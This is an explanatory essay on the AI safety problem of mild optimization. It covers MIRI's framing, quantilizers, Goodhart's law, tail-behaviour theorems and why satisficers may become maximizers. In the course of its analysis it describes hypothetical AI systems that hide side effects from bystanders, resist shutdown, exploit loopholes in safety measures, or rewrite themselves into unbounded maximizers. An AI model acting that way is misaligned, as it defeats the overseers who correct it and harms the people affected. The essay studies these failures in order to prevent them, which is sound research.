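# Mild optimization: the problem of building AI systems that do not push their objectives to extremes

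## What is mild optimization, and where did the problem come from?

Mild optimization is the open problem in AI safety of designing a system that does a job well enough and then stops, instead of searching for ever more extreme ways to raise its score. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, named the problem in 2015 and 2016. They had in mind systems far more capable than any that existed then.

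The standard example comes from *Mild optimization*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where MIRI's researchers wrote up their ideas. Someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops. The worry is that a different system would go on to fill the galaxies with pink cars because it is still trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The idea is also called "soft optimization", and the page offers a dozen other names, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation", so people could evidently recognize the idea well before anyone could define it.

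The worry that a system asked for one car might fill galaxies comes from how such a system would choose what to do.

### Objectives, expected utility and maximizers

The designers start by writing down an objective, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. They can rarely write down everything they care about, so the objective is usually a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it crashes the market in the process. Money is the proxy here, and the objective omits the operators' wish for the market to survive.

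No agent knows for certain how its actions will turn out, so it has to work with averages. Write U(o) for the score, or utility, of an outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all the outcomes o.

An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth nothing has an expected utility of 9. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

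Real programs only approximate this. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, imagines the program behind the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey writes a scoring function, a routine that predicts the expected score of any given action, and a search that looks through actions for a while and outputs one with a relatively high score. In mathematics, "argmax" means the option with the highest value. Soares calls the search "sorta-argmax" because there may not be time to check every action.

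The car painter could instead have an objective that looks as modest as possible, worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car earns nothing. But the expected utility of a plan is now the probability that at least one car ends up pink, so a maximizer will choose a plan with a probability of 0.9999 over one with a probability of 0.999, whatever else comes with it. There is nearly always something more it can do to raise that probability, such as adding another coat, posting a guard on the garage, or painting a second car in case the first fails to qualify. Soares makes the same point about the broom, whose goal of one full cauldron is bounded but becomes open-ended when the broom maximizes the *expectation* of reaching it.

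A maximizer pursues any available gain, even one of 0.0009. Calling that gain "small" has no meaning, because utilities have no natural unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) notes in a review of the subject that only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful. Multiplying every score by a million turns the gap of 0.0009 into a gap of 900 but changes none of the agent's choices. So the designers have to change something other than the scale of the scores. They can add a penalty for further effort to the objective, or they can replace the rule "pick the highest".

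### Measuring selection in bits

Describing optimization as "hard" or "mild" suggests that it can be measured. The usual candidate for a measure comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, counting those at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and dividing that count by the total. The result, p, is the chance of doing at least as well by picking an outcome at random. Optimization power is log₂(1/p), in bits.

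An agent that picks the best of 1,024 possible paint jobs has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which takes 10 bits of optimization because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Landing anywhere in the top half takes one bit. The second best of eight outcomes takes two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to roughly the best one in a million. If some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, the measure uses the probability of doing at least this well under a reference distribution instead of a plain count.

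Yudkowsky's measure of optimization depends on how rare a result is, not on how much work went into finding it. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization on Yudkowsky's measure. Anyone who wants an AI system to "try less hard" therefore has to decide whether that means less effort or less rare results.

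### From Bostrom's paperclips to an open problem

The worry reached a wide readership in 2014 through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One failure he describes is "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense. Capping the goal does not obviously help. Bostrom imagines an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never fully rule out that it hallucinated making them, so it may always expect to gain more by checking again than by stopping. In *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, the order is for only ten paperclips, and the AI still has a reason to keep checking. This is the same problem as the car painter's, except that the remaining doubt is about the AI's own count.

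MIRI's first technical agenda came out the same year and did not include mild optimization. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out three challenges in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent cooperates with its programmers as they fix the design, since early mistakes are inevitable. The third, which they called error tolerance, later included mild optimization. In 2014 it covered agents that accept correction, agents that switch goals on command without trying to cause or prevent the switch, and agents with an incentive to have little effect on the world. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that simple penalties for deception and manipulation would work. They argued that a penalized agent would still have reasons to resist modification and would look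 for a way around the technical definition of "manipulation".

In November 2015 MIRI announced a paper by its research fellow Jessica Taylor on the "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from the better actions in a reference distribution instead of taking the best one. MIRI presented it as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for any option that clears a set threshold. Work on error tolerance had mostly concerned how an agent responds when its operators try to correct it. Taylor's proposal changed how the agent chooses actions, so that a flawed objective would do less damage even if nobody noticed the flaw.

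By then some of MIRI's researchers were also rethinking what the first very capable AI system should be for. A task-directed AI carries out limited jobs that its users set. Taylor explained the idea in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. "Build a million houses" and "cure cancer" count as tasks, although people would have to help clarify what makes a good house. "Learn human values and do whatever humans would endorse after enough reflection" does not count, because it is too abstract. The researchers hoped that a task-directed system could do enough to avert a global catastrophe, so that people could then work on more ambitious systems under less time pressure. Taylor was not sure of this, and listed the claim that building task-directed AI is a good idea as one of the agenda's assumptions.

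Mildness matters a great deal to this plan because a job is only limited if the system treats it as finished at some point. In March 2016 Yudkowsky listed mild optimization among the open problems for task-directed AI. He asked that the system not search so hard that it finds every loophole in its other safeguards, and that its mildness be reflectively stable, meaning roughly that the system would not approve of building a less mild optimizer to do the job for it.

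### The 2016 statement of the problem

Later in 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of the problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda that listed mild optimization as the seventh of its eight topics. The discussion of it starts from three cases. In the first, a system is told to make paperclips, and it uses every resource and trick to make as many as physics allows. In the second, it is told to make only 1,000, and it uses every resource and trick to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors weren't faulty. In the third, the designers have added a penalty for side effects, and the system uses every resource and trick to keep bystanders from noticing it.

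The objective gets more careful from one case to the next, but the behavior stays just as extreme. Taylor and colleagues want the system to "not try so hard". It should use enough resources to achieve its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, through plans that are clever enough but not maximally clever. The problem is how to design systems and objectives that optimize no more than they have to, in this intuitive sense.

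That is more a wish than a definition, and it combines several properties that can occur separately. A system might use very little electricity to find an extremely clever plan, or spend a lot of money on a dull plan that is nearly certain to work. Taylor described the idea more narrowly in the talk. A robot that walks over and makes a sandwich might have a 99.9% chance of success, and a plan that also stops people from switching the robot off might raise that to 99.9999%. A mild optimizer would stop looking once it had a plan with a 99.9% chance of success.

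The first good-enough plan a satisficer finds may already be extreme. The agenda raises this objection to satisficing, which Bostrom had suggested as a remedy while admitting the flaw. If someone asks a clever system for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would easily pass the threshold. Stopping early helps only if the system considers the easy plans before the drastic ones.

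### Why weakness was not an acceptable answer

Taylor and colleagues granted that mild optimizers already existed, in a sense. Many AI systems in 2016 were mild only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder. People also limited some systems deliberately. Game designers often restrict how far ahead the computer searches, because their real goal, to challenge the human player but not too much, is very hard to write down. Machine-learning engineers use early stopping, which means halting training before a model fits its training data as closely as it could, because a model trained too long does worse on new data.

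The agenda rejected weakness as a long-term solution, ruling out any approach that depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or being unable to think of a particular strategy. One reason, taken from the researcher Paul Christiano, is that if a safety technique stops working as systems get smarter, a gap opens between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently with it. The pressure to use the unsafe version then grows with every advance.

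The other reason is that a safeguard of this kind can fail without warning. Suppose a program learns to play a video game by trying to raise its score. While it is a mediocre player, it plays more or less as the designers intended. If it gets good enough to find a glitch that yields enormous scores, it switches to exploiting the glitch, even though its objective hasn't changed and the weaker version would have passed every test. Soares is stricter about the related problem of shutdown, arguing that people shouldn't run code that would try to resist being shut down, even if they are convinced the attempt would fail.

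Insisting on solutions that survive any increase in ability has a drawback, though, because the systems in question did not exist and nobody could experiment on them. *Mild optimization* accepts this. It considers the failures it is most concerned with, such as a mild agent building a second AI that optimizes hard, difficult to produce in existing machine-learning systems or to represent faithfully in a toy problem. It concludes that the main way forward is "unbounded analysis", the mathematical study of idealized agents with no limits on computation. The 2016 agenda was more hopeful about experiments.

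### What the agenda proposed to try

Taylor and colleagues called mild optimization "a wide-open field of study" and suggested four places to start.

One was a regularizer against excess optimization. In machine learning, a regularizer is an extra penalty during training, typically one that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Here it would penalize displays of high intelligence, with the aim of producing a system that reaches its goal quickly and with little waste, rather than one that is merely less intelligent. Penalizing optimization requires measuring it, and the agenda acknowledged that nobody knew how. Seven years later, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* still had no satisfactory measure. Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than the next. The review tried to fix this by measuring every utility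 relative to the worst possible outcome. That fails too, because adding an imaginary outcome that is bad enough, even one with zero probability, can make the measured optimization arbitrarily low.

A second suggestion was to build test environments like classic Atari games, with deliberate bugs that a player could exploit through an especially clever sequence of moves. Researchers could then compare methods by whether they produce players that score well without exploiting the bugs, looking for methods likely to work in other settings too. This was the easiest of the four ideas to start on with the tools of 2016.

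The third was to extend Taylor's quantilizers to settings where it is hard to specify the reference distribution they draw from.

The last depended on progress with another of the eight topics, building systems without the usual incentives to acquire resources and resist interference. If a system had no tendency to modify itself or hand its computing over to machines elsewhere, its designers could reduce its abilities until it could achieve only good-enough results, and trust it to stay at that level. This brings back the limit on ability that the agenda had refused to rely on, but only for systems with no inclination to remove it.

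## Why would pushing an objective to its extreme go wrong?

The case for mild optimization rests on the claim that a proxy can track the designers' goal in every situation they have looked at and still fail at the extreme values of the proxy that a powerful optimizer reaches. This kind of failure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

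Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and not all of them are reasons to optimize less. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, distinguished four types, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined more carefully. Two of the types involve somebody interfering. In the causal type, acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes three causal structures in which a model that ignores causation ends up misaligned with the goal. In the adversarial type, other people or agents exploit the measure for their own ends. The usual story is that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

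### Noise and extremes

Regressional and extremal failures need no interference. Choosing options by their proxy value is enough to produce them.

The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose an employer hires on a test score that is the sum of ability and luck, both following bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is luck. A candidate who scores 4 points above the mean is probably about 2 points better than average, and one who scores 6 points above is probably about 3 points better. The employer should expect the top scorer to be less able than the score suggests, but hiring someone with a lower score would be worse on average.

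The extremal effect arises when situations in which the proxy takes an extreme value are unlike those in which it was observed to track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. A simplified model may fit well over the observed range but badly outside it, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when wind gauges read too low above the speed they were built for, so the same reading goes with far more damage. In both cases, optimizing less helps because it keeps the system in the range where the proxy still works.

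Garrabrant's example of the extremal effect gives each option two numbers, a proxy value U and a true value V. Both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so each extra point of U comes with 0.8 extra points of V on average. The example then limits what is possible by keeping only the points inside a disc, say those with U² + V² < 9. An agent draws some number of options at random and takes the one with the highest U. The typical results are roughly as follows.

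| Options drawn | Proxy value of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 2.9 | 0.55 |
| 1 billion | almost 3 | 0.04 |

The true value peaks at around a hundred draws, which is six or seven bits of optimization. Up to that point the correlation determines how much V comes with a high U, but beyond it the edge of the disc limits V. When U is 2.9, V can't exceed √(9 − 8.41), or about 0.77, and as U approaches 3 the largest possible V falls to zero. Without the edge, the best of a million draws would have a U of about 4.8 and a V of about 3.9, and more searching would always help.

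Ordinary data would give little warning of this, because the edge removes only about 3 points in every 100 and the rest are still strongly correlated. The outcome isn't very bad, though. A true value of zero is the average for the disc, so the agent has lost its gains but done no worse than a random draw.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

The disc is an arbitrary shape, but limits of this general kind are common because resources are scarce. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that, as a result, an optimizer whose objective includes only some of the variables people care about will often set the others to extreme values, since doing so frees up a little more of whatever the objective rewards.

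Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this idea. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. Their example is a content recommendation system, where people care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

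Suppose the system starts with 1 point each of revenue and engagement and 7 points each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, it reaches 5 points of each of the four, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But further gains in revenue and engagement would still raise the proxy, so the optimizer continues until those two reach about 7.07 points each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

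Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down at all, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could give up a little of an unmentioned attribute to get more of something the proxy counts. Their main theorem gives the condition under which this is arbitrarily bad for people. Roughly, no gains in the other attributes can make up for an unlimited loss of one. The unmentioned attribute must also be able to fall far enough, which is why the loss in the example stops at 14.1 when the attributes can't go below zero.

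A designer might object that nobody has to leave an attribute out entirely. The philosopher Neth (2026) makes a similar criticism of the model in *Against Proxy Optimization*: a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be simpler than the true utility function. The theorem doesn't cover such proxies, though they are just as worthy of study.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. It assumes that the set of possible states is bounded. Optimizing such a proxy will lead to a state where nobody can get more of one attribute without losing some of another, but people may not like that state. Even if people rate one of these efficient states very low, some proxy of this kind has it as its optimum. For example, a restaurant agent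 whose proxy includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

So Neth's criticism limits the result but doesn't remove the worry. An objective that mentions everything rules out waste and usually the worst outcome too. Cross and colleagues find that an optimizer can reach the worst state only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape, which they call "not terribly natural".

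### How heavy the tails are

The disc and content feed examples both depend on a hard limit. But noise alone can also make selection fail if extreme values are common enough, so the reassuring conclusion about the regressional effect depends on assuming a bell curve.

The result of pushing an objective to its extreme depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Height has a light tail, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, whereas wealth has a heavy tail, and some people are many thousands of times as rich as the average person. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They keep only the top fraction of options by M and work out what happens to G as that fraction shrinks. For most of their results, they assume the error is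 independent of the goal.

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the average goal rises steadily with more selection, even though the proxy gradually becomes useless for telling the top options apart. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, the average goal rises and then stalls. Past a certain threshold, any further increase in the proxy comes entirely from the error.

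With a power-law error, which has a much heavier tail, stronger selection first raises the average goal value, then lowers it back toward that of a random draw. This happens because the larger a power-law error already is, the further beyond that point it can be expected to go. For example, suppose the error's density falls as the 3.5th power of its size, and selection keeps only options whose proxy is at least 10. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to qualify, and its proxy then averages 16. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its proxy then averages about 16.7, so among the options that qualify, the worthless ones tend to have higher proxies.

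If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide among the highest-scoring options, because extreme scores then come mainly from extreme values of the goal. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative, though this may take a great deal of selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the harm begins only at about the best one in four million options.

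As a rule of thumb for the less forgiving case of a bounded goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on the error having a heavy tail and don't apply to the bell-curve case.

When the error is independent of the goal, as in all of these results, a better option always has a better chance of clearing the threshold, so the selected options can't be worse on average than a random draw. For them to be worse, the error must depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a slightly heavier tail for worse options. As selection tightens, the expected value of the goal falls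 without limit.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) looked further at what happens when the goal and the error are not independent. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selection still raises the goal without limit, even when the two are correlated. In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to go with low goal values, so selection drives the goal down to its minimum.

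Oddly, in that second case the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. With the smallest possible error set to 1 and the proxy threshold at 10, the formula gives an expected goal of about 0.01 for a power law whose density falls as the cube of the error, and about 0.001 for one that falls as the fourth power. Whether the overrated options are also the bad ones therefore matters at least as much as the weight of the tail.

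### How much information a safe objective needs

The obvious remedy is to write a better objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about what people want the objective would need to contain.

Marklund and colleagues first define catastrophe as performance below a threshold set somewhere between two values. The higher one, "contemporary value", is the value of useless but harmless behavior, such as that of a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. The lower one, "primordial value", is the value of what a superintelligent robot would do if it maximized a random objective. It would rearrange the world into something that has nothing to do with what people want.

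In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare the outcome with a world in which nobody deploys the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, but that is not a catastrophe. They therefore measure how far the agent has moved the world from that baseline toward a world unrelated to human preferences. In their small grid example, those two worlds are worth about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has destroyed half the value people would have had without it.

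The main theorem of the first paper puts a lower limit on the information that a safe objective must carry:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D.

An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Here p is the highest attainability of any outcome. D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and what a maximizer of a random objective would achieve.

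A toy case in the paper shows where the formula comes from. Outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe and a 1 in a million chance of being attainable, all independently. Suppose also that most policies, say 90%, nevertheless lead to safe outcomes, so an agent that picks a policy at random is fairly safe. The designer has to rank the outcomes before knowing which are attainable. The agent then learns which are attainable and brings about the highest-ranked of them.

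Ranking one safe outcome first achieves almost nothing, because that outcome will be attainable only once in a million times. The designer needs to rank about a million safe outcomes before at least one is likely to be attainable. For a safe result even half of the time, D is about 4 bits, so the objective must carry at least 4 million bits of information about what people want. An agent whose objective carries less information than this does worse than one acting blindly.

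Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the bound is not a serious obstacle with these numbers. It becomes a serious obstacle when outcomes are long and detailed. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list of fallbacks might have millions or billions of entries.

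This argument depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, even one that differs only in the color of a single car. The designer then has to specify the value of every outcome separately. Real objectives don't work like that, because people and learned models both generalize from one case to similar ones.

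Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that grouping may not help much, because if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, a group is no easier to reach than any of its members.

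That seems right for small groups of near-identical outcomes but less convincing for broad ones. If a single group could include most of the futures in which people are alive and in charge of their affairs, a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and 1/p would be close to 1. The theorem would then require very little information. The difficulty would be describing that group so that the description still holds when an agent searches for edge cases, and the theorem avoids this problem by assuming the groups are known. The paper also finds that a suitably constrained agent can do better than a blind one with very little information, which supports mildness more directly.

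### Proxies that pass the test

Designers can test an objective before relying on it. Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimize without limit. The agent's values are a proxy for human values, and such a proxy is catastrophic if unlimited optimization drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever route it takes.

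The smallest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which makes four states. People most want both trains to go straight. One unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

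The agent agrees exactly with people on three out of four states. It would pass a test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the states, and would then crash the trains.

The general theorem covers any finite world in which people rate no state as perfect and don't value all states equally. If the test allows disagreement on even one state, a catastrophic proxy can pass it. Twenty switches make over a million states, and the test would have to require agreement on every one of them to rule out such a proxy.

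If people do rate some states as perfect, the requirement loosens, and it loosens further the more such states there are. As long as people assign at least three different values to the states, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If a tenth of all states were perfect, any test that allowed disagreement on less than a tenth of states would rule out total catastrophe, though not lesser failures.

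In a continuous world, even that protection disappears. The test allows the proxy to differ slightly from the human value function everywhere, and by more in a small share of randomly sampled states. However strict the test is, some catastrophic proxy will pass. Cross and colleagues build one by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the worst possible state, high enough to be the new maximum. Random sampling will almost never hit the spike, but a powerful enough optimizer will reach it.

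### From the theorems to real systems

These theorems show only what can exist, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They call their spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies passing a strict test would be well aligned. They don't estimate how often training would produce a catastrophic proxy, because that would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might yield. Assuming that simpler functions are more likely wouldn't determine this distribution, because the probabilities would still depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

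The objection is strong, because optimization can find a spike but doesn't create it. Still, a rough calculation suggests why rare errors are harder to dismiss when a maximizer chooses. Suppose training gives each of a million states an independent one-in-a-million chance of a badly inflated score. There is then about a 63% chance that at least one state has such a score, and if one does, the maximizer will pick it. An agent choosing at random would almost never pick such a state. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, as does Marklund and colleagues' first theorem. If errors cluster, as one would expect of a learned function that changes smoothly from one state to the next, there are fewer separate chances for one to occur, and testing a sample of states is more likely to catch it.

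In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further than the theorems. Selection stays useful only if the error's tail is lighter than the goal's. They think this error can grow along many unconstrained dimensions, and nobody can measure it because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system. They conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimization, because no one can tell in advance where optimization will start to do harm.

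The first half of that conclusion is weakly supported. Being unable to measure a tail isn't evidence that it is heavy, and the theorems cover only a few families of distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their own discussion of deployed algorithms "somewhat speculative", since the error there probably depends on the goal. The argument for a limit is stronger as a precaution, but stopping early gives up benefits wherever the proxy was sound.

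A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that the failure can occur without unusual conditions. They model a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Yet the candidate that scores highest on the designers' measure scores 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice, and the designers in it make a large mistake, overstating by a factor of ten how firmly users hold to their original tastes.

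Marklund and colleagues observe that most documented cases of systems exploiting their objectives have been benign, and that designers can usually patch a loophole once they find it. They worry that a sufficiently capable system would have more loopholes available than anyone could list in advance. Whether it would depends on how errors are distributed across the options a strong search can reach, which has to be measured in real systems. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of which practical tasks have heavy-tailed errors, so developers would know where hard optimization is most likely to backfire.

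## What would a satisfactory mild optimizer have to do?

Designers who can't tell in advance where their objective will fail need a system that doesn't push it to extremes. Such a system would have to meet seven requirements. No single document lists them all, but MIRI's researchers stated most of them in passing, mainly in Yudkowsky's *Mild optimization* and the 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues.

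1. It gets the job done with adequate probability. Taylor and colleagues ask for "pretty high probability", which becomes precise once the users pick a number, for example that the chosen plan must have at least a 0.95 chance of success. A car painter that does nothing all day is perfectly mild and fails this requirement.

2. It does not hunt for loopholes in its goal or its safety measures. In *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky considers a system with a penalty for side effects. If the definition of a side effect has even a subtle flaw, a system that pushes the penalty as close to zero as possible will tend to break it. A mild system would get the penalty fairly low and leave it there.

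3. It is reflectively stable. Given the chance to rewrite itself or design a successor, it would choose only a design that is also mild. Yudkowsky considers this the key difficulty. A car painter violates it by swapping its own decision rule for a maximizer's, on the grounds that the swap is easy and gets the car painted.

4. Harder optimizers that it builds or allows to arise count against it. Yudkowsky compares a very clever person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, because that takes less effort than working. The person hasn't tried hard, but the result is still hard optimization. The requirement also covers optimizers that emerge as a side effect, inside the system or in its surroundings.

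5. Its degree of mildness is adjustable and stays where the users set it. This is also from *Mild optimization*. A satisficer's threshold looks like such a dial but isn't one, because lowering it from 0.95 to 0.5 lets in lazier plans without keeping out any extreme ones. A working dial would be valuable, given Marklund and colleagues' result that a suitably constrained agent does better than one that acts blindly.

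6. It works for agents with limited computing power. Arbital's *Other-izing* points out that no real agent can compute the expected utility of every possible action. A rule such as "rank all possible plans and take one from the middle" therefore fails. Taylor and colleagues also reject solutions that work in theory but cost too much to use.

7. It still holds as capability grows, which is the condition Taylor and colleagues put on all their topics. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An incompetent one is fairly safe because it would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause serious harm. That safety comes entirely from weakness, so it disappears as the agent improves.

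### Why satisficing fails

Satisficing is the natural first candidate, since the whole idea is to stop at good enough. There are two ways to write it down.

One approach is to put the limit in the objective, as with the car painter's score of 1 for at least one pink car and 0 otherwise. That agent is still a maximizer, so it prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance. Yudkowsky argues that if every plan can be made slightly better by using one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule), the agent will use up all the energy in the universe.

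The other way is to put the limit in the decision rule, so that the agent may carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. The plans with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are now equally acceptable, and so is a modest plan with 0.96. The agent has no reason to go beyond the modest plan, but the rule also allows extreme plans. Turning all reachable matter into pink cars, for example, might succeed with a probability of 0.99999999. What the agent does depends on which acceptable plan it considers first, as in the case of the 1,234,567 paperclips.

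The rule also permits pointless failure. An agent with a plan worth 0.98 could carry it out 97% of the time and do something worthless the other 3%, because 0.97 × 0.98 is still just above 0.95. Arbital notes that people would be fairly disturbed to see an otherwise well-behaved system do this.

The problem is worse if the score has no upper limit. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by Stuart Armstrong, considers a satisficer that aims for an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. It would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected total is 10, even though it would almost certainly make none.

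An obvious fix is to add an upper bound. Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, looked at an agent that keeps its expected score between a lower and an upper bound. In general, the agent won't turn itself into a maximizer of that score, because a maximizer might overshoot the upper bound. But in one of his examples, the agent will see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and choose one as its score. If the bounds are just below and just above 2/3, the average of the larger number, the agent has to choose the larger number nearly every time, which amounts to maximizing. Armstrong calls the design "not useful for anything directly".

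A ceiling wouldn't make the car painter safe either. With bounds of 0.95 and 0.97, it could act at random, with a 0.96 probability of launching the plan that uses up all reachable matter and a 0.04 probability of doing nothing. Its expected score would fall inside the bounds.

### Approving of oneself and approving of nothing else

A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it can approve of building another agent that uses the same rule. It is reflectively stable if the agent would approve *only* of building such agents. *Reflective stability*, another Arbital page, defines stability for one feature of an agent at a time, so an agent can be stable in its goal but unstable in how hard it pursues it.

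Caring only about paperclips is a stable feature, because a paperclip maximizer would reject a successor that cared about staples and so made fewer paperclips. On Yudkowsky's account, satisficing is consistent but unstable. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can approve of a successor that also satisfices, since it expects that successor to reach 0.95, but it can approve of a maximizer for the same reason.

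In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong goes further and argues that a satisficer able to improve itself has a reason to become a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the best available decision, so its expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. If the satisficer's own strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it can reach its threshold more easily by becoming a maximizer, which then chooses the strategy.

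This shows that the switch is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer needs it. Several commenters asked why an agent that already expects to meet its target would switch. One of them, BruceyB, answered with the example of a game show. A contestant who wants an expected 9 paperclips faces a coin toss. She gets 8 if she loses, and if she wins, she can either take 9 or refuse them and get 10.

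As a satisficer, she would take the 9 because it meets her target. Her expected total before the toss is therefore the average of 8 and 9, or 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9. Rewriting herself is the only choice that meets the target.

The example depends on the contestant making each decision separately. An agent that commits to a whole strategy before the toss could plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. But in this game it would behave just like a maximizer, so the designers would gain little.

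By 2017 Armstrong had concluded that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, which contradicts Yudkowsky. They seem to disagree mostly about how strictly to define "consistent". Satisficers can approve of staying as they are in many situations, but not in the game show.

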